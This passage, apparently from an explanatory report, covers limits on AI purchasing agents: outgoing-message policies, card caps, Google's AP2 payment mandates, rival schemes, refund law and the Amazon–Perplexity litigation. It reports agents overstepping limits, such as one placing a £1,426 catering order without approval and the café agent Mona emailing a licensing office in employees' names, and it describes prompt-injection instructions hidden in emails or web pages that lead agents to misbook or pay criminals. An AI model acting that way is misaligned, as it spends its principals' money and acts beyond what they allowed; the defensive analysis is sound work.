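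| Anything in an employee's name | Never | Fixed sender and signature, search for staff names |
| Customer lists, passwords, bank details, or accusations to police or press | Never | Scan of outgoing text, blocked addresses |

This agent has all three properties in Meta's rule, since it reads strangers' emails, has access to customers' data and can write to outsiders. The policy therefore lets it send only filled-in forms without the owner's approval. An injected instruction could still cause a false booking or a needless cancellation, but it couldn't make the agent send a free-text message unless the owner approved it.

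GovTech's last step is to ask what harm can still happen with the controls in place, and the incidents at the Stockholm café can be used as test cases. The policy would have stopped Mona from emailing the alcohol licensing office in employees' names. Switching to another employee's name wouldn't have got an email through, because the program blocks the office's address whatever the signature. The supplier would have received one plain cancellation for each order instead of several marked "EMERGENCY". There would have been at most three orders in 48 hours instead of ten, and no delivery would have come at 5 a.m.

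The benefit is less certain for the drawing of the pavement. The owner would have had to submit it herself, but that step, like a BankID signature, helps only if she looks at the drawing first.

Whether the policy would have stopped the orders for 120 eggs, canned tomatoes, and piles of napkins and gloves also depends on her. Every first order of a product waits for her approval, and in the first week every order is a first order. She would surely have queried eggs for a kitchen with no stove. But she might well have approved 6,000 napkins, since a new café has no record of how many it uses, and the maximum would then have been based on that figure.

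Every limit in the table can only stop or delay a message, and these failures happened because the agent didn't send one. The policy would therefore not have prevented the five missed deadlines at the main wholesaler, or kept the counter stocked when Mona stopped ordering fresh food after the summer. It could even have caused a sixth missed deadline, if the agent sent an order five minutes before the deadline and the program held it for ten. A calendar program that warned the staff at noon when no order had gone out would have helped the customers who walked away at lunch more than the policy would.

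## How can an agent's spending be limited and its authority to pay be shown?

In March 2026, Semafor reported on a student's project in which three people oversaw seven AI agents organising a technology networking event. One agent placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and lost its access to email as a result. Semafor's reporter learned this from another agent, which shared its logs on request. Semafor didn't report whether anyone paid the caterer.

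The loss of email suggests the agent ordered by email, which requires no card. A caterer who accepts such an order usually sends an invoice later. If the order made a contract, the organisers owe £1,426 even if their agent has only a prepaid card with £50 on it. An operator can reduce this risk by telling its regular suppliers that it honours only orders paid for by card when placed, so a limit on the card also limits the orders.

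### Caps on a card

The simplest limit is a prepaid card, because the agent can't spend more than the balance. A single-use card number works for only one purchase. Many business cards also let the holder set a maximum per purchase or per day and restrict the card to approved sellers. The issuer, rather than the agent, enforces these rules.

A cap on each order, the most obvious choice, misses a lot. For example, the baker's agent might place five orders of €280 with one supplier on Monday and five more on Tuesday, or ten orders of €25 with that supplier in a single day.

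| Limit | Ten orders of €280 over two days | Ten orders of €25 in one day |
|---|---|---|
| €300 per order | Allows all ten, €2,800 | Allows all ten, €250 |
| €300 per day | Allows two, €560 | Allows all ten, €250 |
| €600 per month | Allows two, €560 | Allows all ten, €250 |
| One order per supplier per day | Allows two, €560 | Allows one, €25 |

No limit on money stops the small orders. If each of ten €25 orders includes a €10 delivery charge, the baker pays €100 for delivery instead of the €10 she would have paid for one combined order. The Stockholm café's ten orders in 48 hours wasted money the same way. Only a limit on how often the agent may order prevents this, and the operator's program may have to enforce that limit if the card issuer doesn't offer one.

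A per-order cap can also encourage an agent to split a large purchase into smaller ones. If a baker's agent needs €900 of boxes before Easter and each order is capped at €300, it may place three €300 orders, which defeats the cap's purpose. A monthly cap prevents this, but the baker then has to raise it for Easter.

Card limits also don't show what the baker wanted. Her bank sees the same €240 payment to a packaging firm whether the agent bought the right boxes or the wrong ones.

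### A mandate, step by step

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits. Google launched the best-documented version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It originally used an "intent mandate" for the user's request and a "cart mandate" for the final basket (PYMNTS, *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*). According to Nawrocki's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (2026), a new version in April 2026 added purchases made while the user is away.

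The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, uses two linked records. The checkout mandate describes the goods and goes to the seller. The payment mandate, in AP2's narrower sense of the term, describes the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each record starts as an "open" version that contains only limits and becomes a "closed" version for one purchase.

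Suppose the baker wants her agent to buy 600 boxes overnight from either of two suppliers for at most €260. The agent drafts the two open mandates. A separate screen then shows her the limits, and she confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. Ordinary code, not a language model, has to run this screen so that the agent can't describe one set of limits and have her sign another. The signed mandates also name the agent's public key, so a thief can't use them without the matching private key. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample in its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts one hour.

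While she sleeps, the agent fills a basket at one of the suppliers, and the supplier's system returns a signed statement of the goods and the price. The agent writes the closed mandates for this basket and signs them with its own key. Both mandates contain a hash of the supplier's statement, a short code calculated from its text. If anyone later changes the price or quantity in the statement, it will no longer match the hash.

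The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to whoever holds the baker's card details, usually her bank or a digital wallet. That company checks that the amount is at most €260 and that the payee is one of her two suppliers. The card network may check too. If the payment passes these checks, the agent receives a token, a substitute for the card number that is valid for this purchase.

Finally, the agent gives the supplier the token and the checkout mandates. The supplier's system confirms that the basket is the one it signed and that it holds 600 boxes of a permitted type. An order for 6,000 would fail this check even if it fit the budget. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and both companies return signed receipts. A supplier that isn't sure it can meet the baker's conditions can refuse to continue until she approves the final basket herself.

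This arrangement protects privacy because the bank gets the hash but not the list of goods. However, only the seller can notice wrong goods before the sale, and the seller profits if the sale goes through. If the seller skips the check, the mandate and the signed basket would still show the mismatch afterwards.

AP2 has separate limits for the amount of each payment, the total budget, the number of payments and how often the agent may make them. The last three work only if somebody keeps track of the payments. AP2 forbids the agent to present a single-purchase mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. But this rule binds the agent's side, so a seller or bank that keeps no record of its own relies on the agent's software to obey it. A budget also covers only the mandate that contains it, so two mandates with budgets of €300 each allow the agent to spend €600.

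A spending limit can also fail because of confusion over units. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in whole cents, but one example in its documentation gives that maximum as 100.50. The example for the total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. If so, a developer who entered the budget in cents would let the agent spend a hundred times too much, and every check would enforce the wrong limit.

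### What the signature proves

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, lists the information a market needs about an agent's purchase: who authorised it, what mandate limited it, which seller the agent chose, whether the service was delivered, and how to reconstruct events later. A valid AP2 mandate provides most of this. It shows that the purchase fell within signed limits and ties those limits to one basket and one payment. It doesn't show that the goods arrived, and the seller's receipt only confirms that the checkout succeeded.

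A mandate also doesn't show that a purchase was sensible. The Stockholm café could have had a valid mandate for 120 eggs even though it had no stove to cook them on. If a web page tricked an agent into choosing the worse of two permitted products, the records would still be in order, though the limits would keep the user from losing more than they had agreed to risk.

The baker may also not have understood the limits. The agent drafts them, and she may approve them as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. In one of AP2's two signing models, the company that provides the agent signs, rather than the baker signing with her own key, and sellers and banks trust that the company obtained her consent. This is easier to set up, but in a dispute between the baker and the company, the record would be the company's own signed account of what she agreed to.

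A mandate therefore helps the user dispute a purchase outside her limits, but makes it harder to dispute one within them that she regrets. Before she signs "up to €2,000 for packaging", she should consider whether she would accept the worst purchase that fits the description.

### The rival schemes

Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with the payment company Stripe have all built alternatives, which differ mainly in what the seller can verify.

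| Scheme | What limits the agent | What the seller can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | Signed limits on goods, sellers, amounts and frequency | That the basket fits the signed limits |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol | A card token for the agent and conditions set by the cardholder | A signature that identifies the agent when it visits the shop |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A card token tied to a registered agent | That the agent is registered and, with Verifiable Intent, what the user authorised |
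| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A token for one seller with a maximum amount and an expiry date | That the token covers this order |

The schemes overlap and can be combined. A shop can use Visa's signature to identify the agent and AP2's mandate to check what the agent may buy, and a careful shop would want both. OpenAI and Stripe designed their protocol for purchases in ChatGPT that the user confirms one at a time, so limits signed in advance were less necessary.

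Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work with AP2. In April 2026, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop common standards starting from these two. The alliance is an industry group best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to FIDO Alliance, members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group working on payments, and OpenAI co-chairs a group on how agents prove their identity. Because the main rivals are working together, a shared format looks more likely than one company's format replacing the others.

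There is much less evidence of use than of support. PYMNTS reports that more than 60 firms, including American Express and PayPal, backed AP2 at its launch, but backing a protocol takes little commitment. Visa said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, on a network that handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander announced one live payment by an agent, which they described as a first in Europe.

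OpenAI, which had the largest audience, also had the clearest setback. It opened a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, then said the following March that the first version hadn't been flexible enough and that sellers could use their own checkouts instead. Walmart had found that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to its website. That is evidence about shoppers' habits more than about security, but a mandate scheme can't be shown to be useful until people buy things through it. Agents that already shop for real businesses often do without one. For example, Luna, which runs Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, had a company credit card.

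### When the agent buys the wrong thing

If the agent stays within its limits but buys something unsuitable, the user normally bears the loss unless she has a right to return the goods. If the agent exceeds its limits, her right to a refund from her bank depends largely on whether the payment was "unauthorised".

American law defines "unauthorised" differently for credit and debit cards. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card isn't the holder and lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the holder gets no benefit from it. Under the rules for debit cards and bank transfers, a payment isn't unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The debit rules protect only consumers, while the $50 limit generally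 covers business credit cards too.

A private spending limit may do little to protect a cardholder, as the 1978 Alabama case *Martin v. American Express* shows. Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held Martin responsible because he had voluntarily let the other man use the card. A user who stores her card details with an agent and types "spend no more than $200" is in much the same position. Other courts could be more lenient toward her, but she would be safer with a limit that the card issuer enforces.

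It isn't settled whether an agent can be compared with the associate, because the American definitions concern payments by a *person* other than the account holder. If the agent is merely the user's tool, the user made the payment herself, and no one else's authority is in question. If the company running the agent counts as the person who paid, its authority matters, and so does the fact that the user handed over the card.

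The dispute is sharpest when a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and the agent pays him. The bank can argue that the customer's own software sent the money, so the payment is like a transfer that a swindler persuaded her to make, which American banks generally don't have to refund. The customer can answer that the criminal took control of her software and made the payment himself, as he might with a stolen password. Her argument seems better to me when she neither chose the payee nor saw the instruction, but no court appears to have decided the point.

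Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. However, she can bear the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her login details, and a bank may argue that giving them to an agent was grossly negligent. That argument would be weak if the bank had checked a mandate and still paid outside its limits.

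European law also has a refund rule that suits open mandates. When a payer authorises a card payment without fixing the exact amount, she can claim a refund within eight weeks if the charge exceeds what she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending. Suppose a parent who has never spent more than €80 on party supplies allows an agent to spend up to €500, and it spends €480. She could argue for a refund, though the bank will point out that she approved a limit of €500. Businesses such as the bakery can lose this right under their contract with the bank.

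The same directive complicates purchases that agents make while the user is away. For online payments, banks usually have to obtain two proofs of identity and link them to a specific amount and payee. A fingerprint given on Monday to approve "either supplier, up to €260" doesn't obviously meet that requirement for a €240 payment on Tuesday.

After a refund, the card network's rules determine whether the bank or the seller bears the loss. For online purchases, the seller often does, unless the cardholder passed an extra identity check. Sellers therefore have good reason to want mandates as evidence, but AP2 leaves dispute handling to others and doesn't change who bears the loss.

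### May a shop turn the agent away?

All of this assumes the shop is willing to deal with an agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site, finding that Perplexity had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

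The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users may access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The result depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Judge Smith (2026) concluded in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that it is the customer who accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

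Amazon had argued that the assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. The court worried that this argument could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since much of it concerned the risk that the assistant would not pick the best price or delivery method.

Smith limited the decision to the facts presented so far, left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The decision does not establish that a user is responsible for every payment her agent makes, although a bank will surely quote the passage about tools to argue that she is.

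On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Customers saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

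On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

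For now, an American shop can forbid buying agents in its terms and try to block them, but it can't rely on anti-hacking law to stop a company whose software runs in the customer's browser. Blocking works only if the shop can recognise the agent, so Perplexity had a commercial reason not to have Comet identify itself.

The same conflict affects mandates, because AP2 relies on the seller to sign the basket and check the limits. An agent that a shop has banned can still try to buy there by clicking through the website like a human customer. Only her card's limits would then protect the baker, and the shop would have no record of what she had authorised.
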